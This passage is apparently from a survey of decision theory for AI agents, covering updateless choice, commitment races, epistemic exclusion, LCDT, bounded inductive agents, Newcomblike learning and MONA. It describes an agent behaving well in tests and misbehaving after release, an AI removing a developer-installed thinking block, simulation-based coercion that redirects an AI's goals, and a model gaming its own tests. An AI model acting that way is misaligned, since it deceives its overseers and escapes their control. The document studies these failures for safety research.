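Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a $1 bet on a horse. Suppose a tipster forecasts a win half the time. The horse wins 80% of the races in which the tipster forecasts a win and 30% of the others, so its overall chance is 55%. Someone who ignores the tipster and always bets makes an average of 10 cents a race. Someone who bets only when the tipster forecasts a win makes an average of 60 cents on those races and nothing on the others, which is 30 cents a race overall.

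Good assumed that making the observation does not affect any event that an action's success depends on. For example, listening to a tipster does not change how fast the horse runs. But in Drescher's problem, the predictor leaves the box empty because it knows that the agent will look, so an agent that looks gets $999,000 less than one that does not.

A causal reasoner could reply that looking can't change what is inside the box, because the predictor has already filled or emptied it. But *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (Maher, 1990) shows that causal decision theory can itself advise against a free observation. This can happen when an agent knows that it will use causal decision theory for its later choices and cannot control those choices in advance.

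Experiments can violate Good's assumption in a more ordinary way, because they have effects besides providing information. Pruss (2026) considers a bet on whether a car has more than 10 gallons of gasoline. Running the engine to find out would burn some of the gasoline.

Good's proof also requires observations that don't overlap, so that the agent learns which one of a list of possibilities is true. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. A glance shows where the hand is to within one position. The viewer can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or the same for one that pays $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the viewer bets on even and loses. She loses in the same way wherever the hand points, whereas someone who doesn't look has no reason to bet. She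 can't correct for the error, because she doesn't know which three positions her glance left open. If she did, she would know that the hand was at the middle one. The example depends on a disputed account of perception, but it suggests that an interface that gives an agent blurred information could be worse for the agent than one that gives it none.

Ahmed and Salow instead recommend that an agent make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer. For example, someone betting on a coin that may be biased could program a computer to choose heads or tails according to what the coin is made of, and never find out what that is. The equivalent for an AI would be an interface that lets a fact affect the action without passing it to the decision procedure.

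### Choosing a policy without updating

Updateless choice applies a similar idea to everything an agent learns. The agent uses the probabilities it had before observing anything to choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. It then follows that policy. The agent keeps what it learns but doesn't use it to compare policies.

Suppose a host tosses a fair coin. On heads, the host asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing back. On tails, the host pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads, which the host can check by running a copy of the agent. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450, and refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands heads, an agent that updates on the result expects only to lose $100 by paying, so it refuses. An updateless agent pays, because paying was the better policy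 before the toss. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is rational, since the agent gives up $100 when it knows that the coin landed heads and that it will get nothing back.

The corresponding policy in Drescher's problem is to take one box whatever the simulation shows. An agent with this policy could run the simulation safely, because it would leave the $1,000 behind even if it saw an empty box. But Drescher's agent was already updateless about its observations. It failed because it updated on the results of its own calculations. To do better, it would have to treat a calculated fact like a coin toss and choose using the beliefs it held before the calculation.

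The same game can use a mathematical fact in place of the coin. The host asks for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is even and pays $1,000 if it is odd, on the same terms. An agent that calculates the digit before choosing a policy, and finds that it is even, will refuse to pay. But the digit might still be useful elsewhere, for instance if a quiz-show host asked for it, so the best policy would use it in the quiz and disregard it in the game.

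Such a policy depends on the agent foreseeing both situations. The agent can't learn everything and then pick which facts to use, because its pick would depend on all the facts. Something has to set the policy before the agent learns the facts, or afterwards from a copy of the agent's earlier beliefs. An ideal updateless agent would have no reason to avoid information, since each fact would affect its actions only where the policy allowed. A real agent has to choose which of its past sets of beliefs to trust, and an early set may contain serious mistakes.

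### How long to think before committing

Choosing an early state of belief is harder when other agents face the same choice. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a game in which a person and a powerful predictive agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. The person can't predict the agent but has heard that it predicts people well, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, the most it can still get, so the better predictor ends up with $8 less than the person.

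The agent could adopt a policy of writing 5 regardless of its prediction. A person who knew this would write 5 as well. But if she had already settled on 9, both players would get nothing.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this kind of pressure could lead agents to commit too soon. He uses the example of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws out her steering wheel wins, as long as the other driver sees her do it and can still turn. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

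Kokotajlo argues that being first to commit depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, and has little to do with clock time. An agent that already knows of its opponent's commitment can do no better than give way, so both have a reason to commit before they know much. He compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once. An agent with limited computing power has to decide how much to think before becoming updateless.

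Preventing an agent from running detailed simulations of its opponent would not remove this pressure. An agent playing Chicken can roughly predict what the other driver will do just by thinking about the incentives, and it could regret knowing even that much. It could try to avoid learning more by committing after a few seconds of thought, but it would then know very little about what it was committing to.

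Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. They define bullying as demanding more than a fair share, but one calculates fair shares with the Nash bargaining solution and the other with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the AIs have ten units of fuel to divide and one of them can use at most six. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, the AI that can use all ten gets 6.25 and the other gets 3.75. If the AI that can use all ten follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and insists on 6.25, while the other follows Nash and punishes any demand above 5, each will regard the other as the bully, and neither can back down.

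Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents that see this coming are pushed to commit before they are wise enough to do so, because moving early is an advantage, even though all of them would benefit from waiting. People seldom carry out devastating threats, but he argues that an AI can bind itself more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code. He is not certain the problem is a big one. Agents that gamble on everyone else giving way may do badly over time, and agents shaped by training or evolution may start out with some resistance to threats.

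### Leaving minds out of the world model

Epistemic exclusion would keep an AI from forming knowledge about other minds, whereas updateless agents have that knowledge but restrict how it affects their choices. Yudkowsky (2015) defines it in *Epistemic exclusion* as a limitation that stops an AI from modelling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or allows it only a restricted type of model. Ideally, the AI would also not want to remove the limitation. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had yet investigated how to build a limitation that would last in this way.

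The main obstacle is that most facts are connected to many others. Yudkowsky asks how to make an AI that predicts everything else in the world well but neither knows nor wants to know what is in someone's basement. A row of freezers in the basement would affect the household's electricity bill, the noise in the kitchen and the owner's shopping. An AI that had to predict all of these could form a variable for "whatever draws power below the kitchen", which would function as a model of the basement without being labelled as one.

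His mathematical example is an AI that is an expert mathematician but never finds out whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, and any number whose digits add up to a multiple of 9 is divisible by 9, so the AI would have to avoid applying this rule to 333. It would also have trouble multiplying 3 by 111, because the answer shows that 333 is divisible by 3. The designers would have to damage a good deal of ordinary arithmetic to keep out this one fact.

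Yudkowsky adds that an exclusion may not need to be perfect. Most reasons for having one are practical, so a designer might accept slightly worse predictions about everything else, or a little leftover knowledge of the forbidden subject, if the danger went away.

The best-known proposed use is the "behaviorist genie". A genie here is an AI that carries out particular tasks on command. A behaviorist one could understand machines and materials well but could model minds only in ways its designers had approved. Arbital, an online reference work on making advanced AI safe, compares it to the psychologists who avoided discussing inner mental states. Such an AI would be less able to work out how to manipulate its programmers. It would also be less likely to simulate a person in such detail that the simulation was conscious and could suffer, a possibility known as mindcrime.

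Arbital sketches two ways to build such an agent. An AI that can modify itself would need to detect when it is starting to model a mind, then switch to an approved type of model. The detector would also have to catch models of things that people only partly affect, such as traffic, prices and most of the landscape on Earth. Alternatively, designers could build an AI from algorithms they understand, prevent it from improving itself, and have people approve every new subject it models. People would struggle to keep up with these approvals if the AI tried to start modeling a new subject involving people every second.

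Even if the restriction worked, an AI with only a crude model of people would have trouble understanding what they want, including what they mean by an order. The AI might also learn by trial and error which messages make its programmers approve a plan, which would let it influence them without a detailed model of their minds.

### The fear of distant superintelligences

Some of the interest in exclusion comes from the worry that an AI could be compromised by reasoning about other minds. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* considers an AI that tries to predict how a vastly more capable mind elsewhere in the universe would behave. If the AI simulated a hostile mind in enough detail, that mind might find a way to take control from inside the simulation. The AI might also conclude that the distant mind would do something terrible unless the AI changed its own goals, and then give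 in to a threat it knew of only through its own reasoning.

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a subtler route. Suppose an AI's goal is to do what its programmers want, and it identifies the programmers as the cause of the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could run a million simulations of AIs that the local AI can't tell apart from itself. If the local AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of them, it will put its chance of being the real one at less than one in a million. It will then conclude that the keystrokes come from the superintelligence's simulation, so it will take "what the programmers want" to be whatever the superintelligence has arranged.

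The attack works through the local AI's own model of what the superintelligence would do, so no signal has to travel between the two. If the superintelligence uses logical decision theory, it may choose as if its decision also determined what the local AI predicts it would do, just as the twins' shared reasoning determined both of their choices. The attack therefore requires an AI that reasons about where its observations come from, expects distant minds to use logical decision theory and to care what happens here, and has goals that a change in those beliefs could redirect.

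Arbital suggests designing early AIs so that they never think about aliens. This might be easier than hiding a basement, because there is no visible alien activity to explain. But an AI might still start thinking about aliens if it wonders why people have found no sign of other civilisations. Arbital also recommends a check that uses the AI's direct input, such as a switch the programmers can press, because a belief about simulations cannot change whether the AI has received that signal.

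In comments on these pages, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls it futile to try to keep sophisticated AIs from considering scenarios that humans can imagine. He regards the simulation problem as a failure of learning, because an AI that has acted a hundred times on the belief that it is in a simulation, and has been wrong each time, should learn to stop. He also doubts that an AI should give equal weight to every possible copy of itself. A reply on Arbital is that the superintelligence might really be running the million copies. The AI's belief would then not be a simple mistake, and a method that removes only false beliefs would not remove it. This reply partly answers Christiano's argument about learning, but it does much less to answer his doubt about the weighting, which the whole calculation depends on.

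Yudkowsky responds to Christiano's wider scepticism by arguing that an AI may have a lot of computing power but use only a fraction of it because its goals are limited, while a hostile mind simulated inside it would have no such limits. Christiano thinks that an AI capable of this would need to judge its own weaknesses accurately anyway, and that solving that problem would also solve this one.

### Whether a capable AI would remove the block

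In *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, Lorec (2024) argues that the AI itself would undo the exclusion. In Lorec's scenario, developers have built an AI slightly more intelligent than they are, with goals kind to people, and have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI reads *True Names*, a story by Vernor Vinge in which hackers hunt an unknown criminal whose slow replies suggest he may not be on Earth. It then notices that its thoughts stop whenever it tries to relate distant superintelligences to its own values.

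The AI's developers most likely installed the block to protect it. But the AI can't rule out that alien superintelligences have already taken control of it, installed the block to avoid detection, and are now posing as its developers. Because it cares about the real humanity, it feels obliged to find out, so it removes the block. Lorec would prefer to give the AI sound ways of resisting such influence, but admits to having no idea how.

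The argument assumes that the AI can notice the block. A mechanism that interrupts certain thoughts could well leave a noticeable gap. An AI that had never acquired the relevant concepts would have no such gap to notice, but it could not be exposed to science fiction. Lorec doubts that researchers would learn much about more capable AIs from one this sheltered.

Lorec's scenario also requires the block to have failed before the AI becomes suspicious. To suspect that alien superintelligences have taken control of it and are impersonating its developers, the AI must think about distant superintelligences in relation to its values, which the block is meant to prevent. The scenario therefore shows what might follow from a partial block more than it shows that a complete one would be unstable.

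Even a partial block is better evidence of cautious developers than of an alien attack. The feared attack works through the local AI's thoughts about distant minds, so an alien that blocked those thoughts would cut off its own means of influence. Removing the block would also expose the AI to that attack. An AI that followed this reasoning would have reason to leave the block alone, though it might still want to check who installed it.

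Finally, the AI must be able and willing to edit itself against its developers' wishes. Arbital's design, with its fixed, monitored algorithms, is meant to prevent such editing. Preventing the willingness is harder, because an AI that doubts who its developers are can't find out by asking them. Lorec's objection is most convincing for an AI that rewrites itself freely and whose block on reasoning about other minds is imperfect. Lorec acknowledges that one scenario is weak support for a general conclusion.

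### Planning as if nobody will react

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes a restriction that leaves the world model intact. An agent using LCDT ("lonely causal decision theory") has a causal model, a diagram of which events affect which others, with every decision by an agent marked. It plans with an altered copy of this model. In the copy, it follows each path from its own action to another agent's decision and cuts the last link, so that the decision no longer depends on the agent's action. It treats its own future decisions in the same way. It replaces the missing influence with a fixed estimate of what the other agents will do.

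This removes a motive for deception. Deceiving someone is useful only if it changes what they do, so an agent that expects its words to have no effect on anyone's decisions expects to gain nothing from lying.

Shimi and Hubinger illustrate this with an agent that can't tell whether developers are testing it or have already released it. If it misbehaves in a test, it gets 1 point and the developers stop it. If it behaves well, it gets nothing and moves on, forgetting the test. After release, misbehaving earns 4 points and behaving well earns none. With one test followed by one release, an agent that misbehaves with probability p scores p + 4p(1 − p) on average. This is highest when p is 5/8, so a planner that maximizes its average score will behave well in three tests out of eight and may then misbehave after release.

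An LCDT agent plans as if its behaviour in the test had no effect on the overseer's decision. Misbehaving after release earns 4 points, so the agent misbehaves every time, including in the test, where the developers catch it. It still has a bad goal, but it has no reason to hide that goal.

The agent can't plan to get anything done through other people. As Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge, it cannot even ask a human to open a door, because its plan assumes that the human will do the same thing whether it asks or not. If a person grades its answers, it has no preference among them, since it expects the same grade for all. It also can't foresee harm that depends on how someone reacts. A car that planned this way would pull out in front of another driver without expecting her to brake or swerve.

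The agent's knowledge doesn't correct these plans. It may have watched people open doors on request many times, and its world model may accurately predict that they will do so again, but it cuts the link between its own request and their response each time it plans. In the discussion of LCDT, Holtman points out that his stop-button design uses the same general method, in which the agent plans in a model that its designers have deliberately made less accurate. Another participant suggests that Holtman's altered world is false but consistent, while an LCDT agent may be planning in a world that contradicts itself, where people normally respond to requests but never to the agent's own.

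Shimi and Hubinger think LCDT agents would be most useful for predicting what a person would do or say, since a good prediction doesn't require influencing anyone. An ordinary causal planner might tamper with its own model of the person so that the simulated person always gave the same answer, which would be easy to match. An LCDT agent has no reason to do this, because the simulated person counts as another agent, and it plans as if tampering had no effect on what that person decides.

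LCDT protects people only if the model marks them as agents. If a learned model represents a person as muscles and nerve signals, with no part marked as making decisions, there is no link to cut, and the agent can plan to deceive that person as any other planner could. Shimi and Hubinger suggest teaching the AI to recognise agents as people do, because people tend to see agency in too many things rather than too few. LCDT also doesn't prevent long-term plans that involve no one else. An agent could start building a paperclip factory if, under its fixed estimate of its own later behaviour, it would probably continue the work.

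An LCDT agent could also outwit people in some ways. Holtman gives the example of an agent taking penalty kicks against a human goalkeeper who has learned from its earlier shots. The agent kicks better to the left, so the goalkeeper expects the ball to go left. An LCDT agent assumes that its current kick won't change what the goalkeeper does, but it can still predict a dive to the left, so it may kick right. Shimi and Hubinger's proposal stops the agent from planning to create a false expectation, but not from exploiting one the goalkeeper already has.

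## Agents that see only promised rewards

The agent in the five-and-ten problem went wrong when working out the result of an action it would not take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that never has to work this out. It takes advice from many programs, called hypotheses. In each round, every hypothesis sends the agent only a recommended option and a promised reward. The agent follows one recommendation, receives a reward, and compares it with the reward that hypothesis promised. This agent has limited computing power and learns from experience, and the paper calls it a boundedly rational inductive agent.

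### An offer that defeats an all-knowing agent

The main example is the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The safe option gives a reward of 1/2. The risky option gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, takes the safe option, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent knows every logical and mathematical fact, including what its own program will do, and always takes the option worth more. If it knows that it will take the safe option, the risky one is worth 1, so it takes the risky one. If it knows that it will take the risky option, that option is worth 0, so it takes the safe one. Both cases end in contradiction, so no such agent can exist. The standard theory of rational choice assumes that an agent knows all such facts, so it doesn't determine a choice in this problem. The five-and-ten agent, by contrast, reached a consistent answer, though a bad one.

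Oesterheld and colleagues admit that the offer is extreme and unrealistic. They use it because any two players who reason about each other face a milder form of the same problem, since each may gain by proving the other's prediction wrong.

A second example involves no self-reference. One option gives a reward equal to the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1, and the other gives 0.6. Under the standard theory, an agent should calculate the digit, which is probably beyond any real computer. A sensible agent would treat 0 and 1 as equally likely, expect a reward of 1/2 from the first option, and take the 0.6, and the theory should explain why.

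### No overestimation, and coverage by testing

In each round, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will receive, as a number between 0 and 1. Two requirements define a boundedly rational inductive agent.

The first is that it must not overestimate. Over T rounds, its average overestimation is

(1/T) × Σ (estimate − reward)

and in the long run this must not stay above zero. The requirement is weak by itself, because an agent that always estimates 0 can meet it while choosing as badly as it likes.

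The second requirement, coverage, concerns the hypotheses the agent rejects. A hypothesis outpromises the agent in a round if its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. If this happens in only finitely many rounds, coverage requires nothing of the agent for that hypothesis. If it happens in infinitely many, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over those tests, of the reward minus the promise. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this record sinks towards minus infinity, which means that the total shortfall of rewards against promises grows without limit.

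Suppose the agent faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer repeatedly, and one hypothesis always recommends the safe option and promises 1/2. Every test of this hypothesis yields exactly 1/2, so its record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate is therefore at least 1/2 from some round onwards. Since the agent must not overestimate, its average reward must also reach at least 1/2 in the long run. The risky option yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the safe option in a share of rounds that approaches 100%.

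The argument doesn't use the reward of 1 that the risky option would have given in the rounds when the agent played safe. In this theory, the reward of an untaken option isn't defined. The agent also doesn't need a probability for its own choice or an account of how a hypothesis arrived at its promise. One hypothesis might be a fixed rule and another contain a detailed world model, but the agent receives the same two items from each.

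This also prevents the spurious counterfactual in the five-and-ten problem from misleading the agent. A hypothesis can recommend the $5 bill and promise $5, but it can't pass the agent a claim that the $10 bill would yield nothing. Another hypothesis can recommend the $10 bill and promise $10. The agent receives $10 every time it tests this hypothesis, so it learns to take the $10. A hypothesis can still contain a false belief that makes an option look bad, but the belief's only effect is to stop that hypothesis from recommending the option.

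A false belief that makes an option look good still reaches the agent's decision procedure. In the adversarial offer, a hypothesis can recommend the risky option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent has to learn from experience that the promise is unreliable.

### An auction among the hypotheses

To show that a computer could run such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues build one around an auction. Each hypothesis has an account that records its wealth, and every round goes as follows:

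1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. In one version, the allowance in round n for the hypothesis in place i on the list is 1/(n × i²).

Suppose the boastful hypothesis, which promises 1 for the risky option, is first on the list, and the honest one promises 1/2 for the safe option. The honest hypothesis has enough wealth to bid 1/2 every time, because it earns back the 1/2 it pays whenever it wins. The boastful hypothesis wins in round 1,000, collects nothing and loses all its wealth. It can't win again until its allowances add up to more than 1/2, which happens at about round 1,650. The next test comes at about round 2,720, and each later gap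 is about 65% longer than the one before. Between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000, the agent tests the boastful hypothesis only 13 more times.

Each hypothesis's allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent's average overestimation can't stay above zero. But the total allowance for each hypothesis grows without limit, so none is shut out for good. Because the agent picks the highest bid, it can suffer the winner's curse in single rounds, but each mistake uses up the wealth the winning hypothesis would need to cause another.

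Oesterheld and colleagues show why an agent can't just drop the promises and follow whichever hypothesis has earned the highest average reward. Suppose the agent may choose between 0.1 and 0.4 in odd rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. One hypothesis always recommends the larger number. Another recommends the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the larger number. If the agent happens to test the first only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, and the worse hypothesis looks better. Because a promise, unlike a past average, applies to a particular round, the first hypothesis can promise 0.9 in an even round, win the auction and deliver that reward.

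The agent must also use slightly more computing power than its hypotheses. If a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice in advance, it could always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. It would repeatedly outpromise the agent, and the agent would never test it because it would never choose the recommended option, so no agent could cover such a hypothesis. The contradiction in the adversarial offer arose because the agent knew its own choice while making it. This design avoids the contradiction partly by ensuring that no single hypothesis can calculate the agent's choice.

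### Oracles that answer at random

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) keep an agent that compares the consequences of its options, but limit what it can find out about programs like itself. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions an ordinary program can't. A reflective oracle takes a threshold and a program that outputs 0 or 1, and reports whether the probability of a 1 is above or below the threshold. If the two are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random. The program may itself consult the same oracle.

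The oracle's random answers prevent paradoxes. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers each way half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where either answer is allowed.

An agent with two options can make its whole decision with a single question. It describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

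(U(risky) − U(safe) + 1) / 2

where U is the expected worth of an option, on a scale from 0 to 1. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when the risky option is better. The agent asks the oracle which side of 1/2 it lies on, and acts on the answer.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, let q be the probability that the agent's program takes the risky option, and suppose that a separate run of the program determines that option's reward. The risky option's average reward is 1 − q and the safe option's is 1/2, so the formula gives 3/4 − q/2. If q were below 1/2, the formula would give more than 1/2, so the oracle would always point to the risky option and q would be 1. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would always point to the safe option and q would be 0. The only consistent value is therefore q = 1/2.

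The mixture earns an average reward of 1/2, the same as always playing safe. Half the time the agent takes the guaranteed 1/2, and otherwise it takes an option that yields a reward of 1 on half of its tries. This average depends on the oracle answering the two runs independently. The inductive agent reaches the same average without randomness.

An agent that can ask the oracle many yes-or-no questions can estimate any probability as closely as it likes, by comparing it with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. The oracle's answers are unreliable only when the probability exactly equals the number it is compared with, because a reliable answer there could let a program contradict itself.

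Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when several of these agents play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle, so when a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play. The agents follow causal decision theory, so both defect in the twins' dilemma.

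An inductive agent that repeatedly faced an exact copy of itself would learn to cooperate. The copy always makes the same choice as the agent, so a hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises the reward for joint cooperation would deliver that reward in every test. Cooperation is much less certain with partners that are not exact copies. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two inductive agents can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself. In their proof, the agents mostly follow the pattern, and each tests alternatives that promise more only in rounds when the other is playing the most damaging reply. If the pattern is cooperation, a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises the top payoff is tested only when the other player is also defecting, so it fails. The definition of coverage allows tests to be unrepresentative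 in this way.

Reflective oracles remain further from practice than the auction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses them to construct strategies that come close to a Nash equilibrium in the long run, even when the players don't know the game. The strategies are limit-computable, which means a program can approach the right answer through repeated revisions, but there may be no way to tell which revision is the last.

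### The price of learning by trial

An inductive agent has to act on every hypothesis that keeps promising more reward than the agent expects, in order to test it. If a hypothesis recommends drinking from an unlabelled bottle and promises a reward of 1, the agent can't dismiss it by reasoning about poisons. Garrabrant saw the same danger in agents that explore at random, but this agent chooses its experiments by how much reward they promise. The theory gives no special weight to disasters, since rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a finite number of bad rounds doesn't change the long-run average.

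In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much such trials can harm a different kind of learner. Their agents choose between two slot machines, one giving a reward of 1 in 70% of plays and the other in 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also has some chance of making the player lose 1,000. An ordinary learner kept playing that machine when 99% of worlds were risky but it initially believed that only 1% were. Its catastrophe rate was 65%, and its median shortfall from the best possible play was about 610. An infra-Bayesian agent, which assumes the worst wherever it has no basis for assigning probabilities, had a catastrophe rate of 4% and a median shortfall of 9.6. An ordinary learner with accurate starting beliefs did equally well.

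When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median shortfall of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary learner. An inductive agent can't protect itself this way, because it would violate coverage if it kept rejecting a high promise on the grounds that testing might be dangerous.

The guarantees also hold only in the limit. An inductive agent may choose badly for its first million rounds and still meet both requirements, and even after that it may make infinitely many mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation so that their theory can apply to any sequence of problems. Their agent will eventually learn to treat distant digits of pi as coin tosses, but it may not do so at first.

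The agent optimises one decision at a time. Suppose it can earn 0.6 today by selling a machine that would otherwise earn it 0.5 every day, and that it will then earn nothing on later days. If a hypothesis recommends selling and promises 0.6, the agent receives the promised reward, so the theory counts selling as the right choice.

Letting hypotheses bid for whole plans creates a new problem, whether or not rivals may take over a plan partway through. For example, a plan that ends in a reward of 0.9 or 0.3, depending on a coin toss halfway through, is worth 0.6 on average. If a rival may take over the plan after the toss for a little more than 0.6, it will do so only after a good toss. The first bidder then collects about 0.6 after a good toss and 0.3 after a bad one, an average of 0.45. It would lose money on average by bidding the plan's full value of 0.6, so the agent may choose a worse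 plan instead. If rivals may not take over, a hypothesis that became rich early can hold on to a plan even after a better one appears.

### Learned values and a predictor

Oesterheld and colleagues note that their agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, in line with evidential decision theory, although no one programmed it with a decision theory. Taking one box reliably brings the large reward, so a hypothesis that promises this reward turns out to be correct.

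Other agents that choose by comparing numbers learn to do the opposite. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates each action's value from the rewards that followed it in the past and gradually shifts towards the action with the highest value. They place these learners in environments that respond both to the action the agent takes and to its policy (the probabilities with which it picks each action).

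In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The values are then:

One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

Taking both boxes looks better by 5 whatever p is, so a learner that starts by mostly taking one box will lower p, which makes both values fall. A learner that converges on this problem and never entirely stops exploring must end up taking both boxes and earning 5, although an agent that always took one box would earn 10.

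Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a learner's value estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing the highest-valued action, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning that each of its actions is the best available given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking both boxes is ratifiable. A learner that stops exploring can still keep taking one box, which isn't ratifiable, because it never finds out that taking both would have paid more.

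The inductive agent and the value learner both work only from numbers, but the predictor can foresee only the inductive agent's experiments. The auction involves no randomness, so a predictor that runs the agent's program can tell when the agent will test one-boxing, and fills the box. The value learner experiments at random, and the predictor sees only the probabilities. Once the learner rarely takes one box, the opaque box is nearly always empty when it does. Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor instead forecasts the action with a fixed accuracy, this becomes an ordinary learning problem. At 90% accuracy, taking one box yields 9 on average and taking both yields 6, so the learner would take one.

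Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, waits in one of them. The best policy is to choose each city with equal probability, as in Garrabrant's coin-matching game. A learner that nearly always takes whichever action currently has the higher value can't settle on this, because as soon as it favours one city, the other becomes safer. Learners that mix their actions more smoothly did better. In a variant whose best policy is to pick one city two thirds of the time, they reliably found that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, simulated learners kept switching between the three moves in longer and longer cycles.

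Bell and colleagues think driverless cars face a real version of this problem. A company could have its cars drive carefully on some randomly chosen days and aggressively on the others, and find that careful driving prevents enough accidents to be worth the extra time. Other drivers wouldn't know which kind of day it was. If the company then made its cars drive carefully every day, people would learn that the cars always give way and would start cutting in front of them. The measured value of careful driving would then be wrong, because it was measured when other drivers expected a mixture.

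One remedy is to attach values to whole policies instead of single actions. The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues tested does this. With $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one, it took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, the point where one-boxing starts to pay more. The designers gave it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test shows that it can calculate the best policy but not that it can learn one.

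### Scores from an overseer

The rewards in these cases came from the world, but they can also come from an overseer who judges what the agent does. An approval-directed agent tries to choose the action that will get the highest score from its overseer, and has no other goal. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks whose decision theory such an agent follows, since the overseer needs one to work out how good an action was and the agent needs one to work out which action will score well.

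Whether the agent takes one box or both in Newcomb's problem depends on what the overseer looks at. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the boxes hold the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000. If the overseer sees only the action and reasons evidentially, it scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. The agent knows that its score depends only on its action, so it takes one box, whether its own reasoning is causal or evidential. If the overseer reasons causally, it treats the contents as fixed and scores taking both boxes 1,000 higher than taking one, so the agent takes both.

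If the overseer instead waits to see how much money the agent has made, the score is that amount, so the overseer's decision theory no longer matters. The agent still has to judge how its action bears on the amount, so its own decision theory determines what it chooses.

| | Overseer sees only the action | Overseer sees the money |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential overseer, causal agent | One box | Both boxes |
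| Causal overseer, evidential agent | Both boxes | One box |

A causal overseer who sees only the action has to estimate what the agent received. After the agent takes both boxes, causal and evidential theorists agree that it probably received only $1,000. If the overseer reports this estimate as the score, the agent will learn to take one box, which the overseer considers a mistake. To make the agent take both, the overseer has to report scores that differ from what it believes the agent received.

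Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer to settle such questions should have it assign the score before it observes any results. Those scores will be less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer looks at both the action and the world, designers have to make sure the two decision theories agree. The proofs cover single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and they assume the overseer knows everything the agent knows.

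In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind test a training method with the same division of labour. They train an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Under MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

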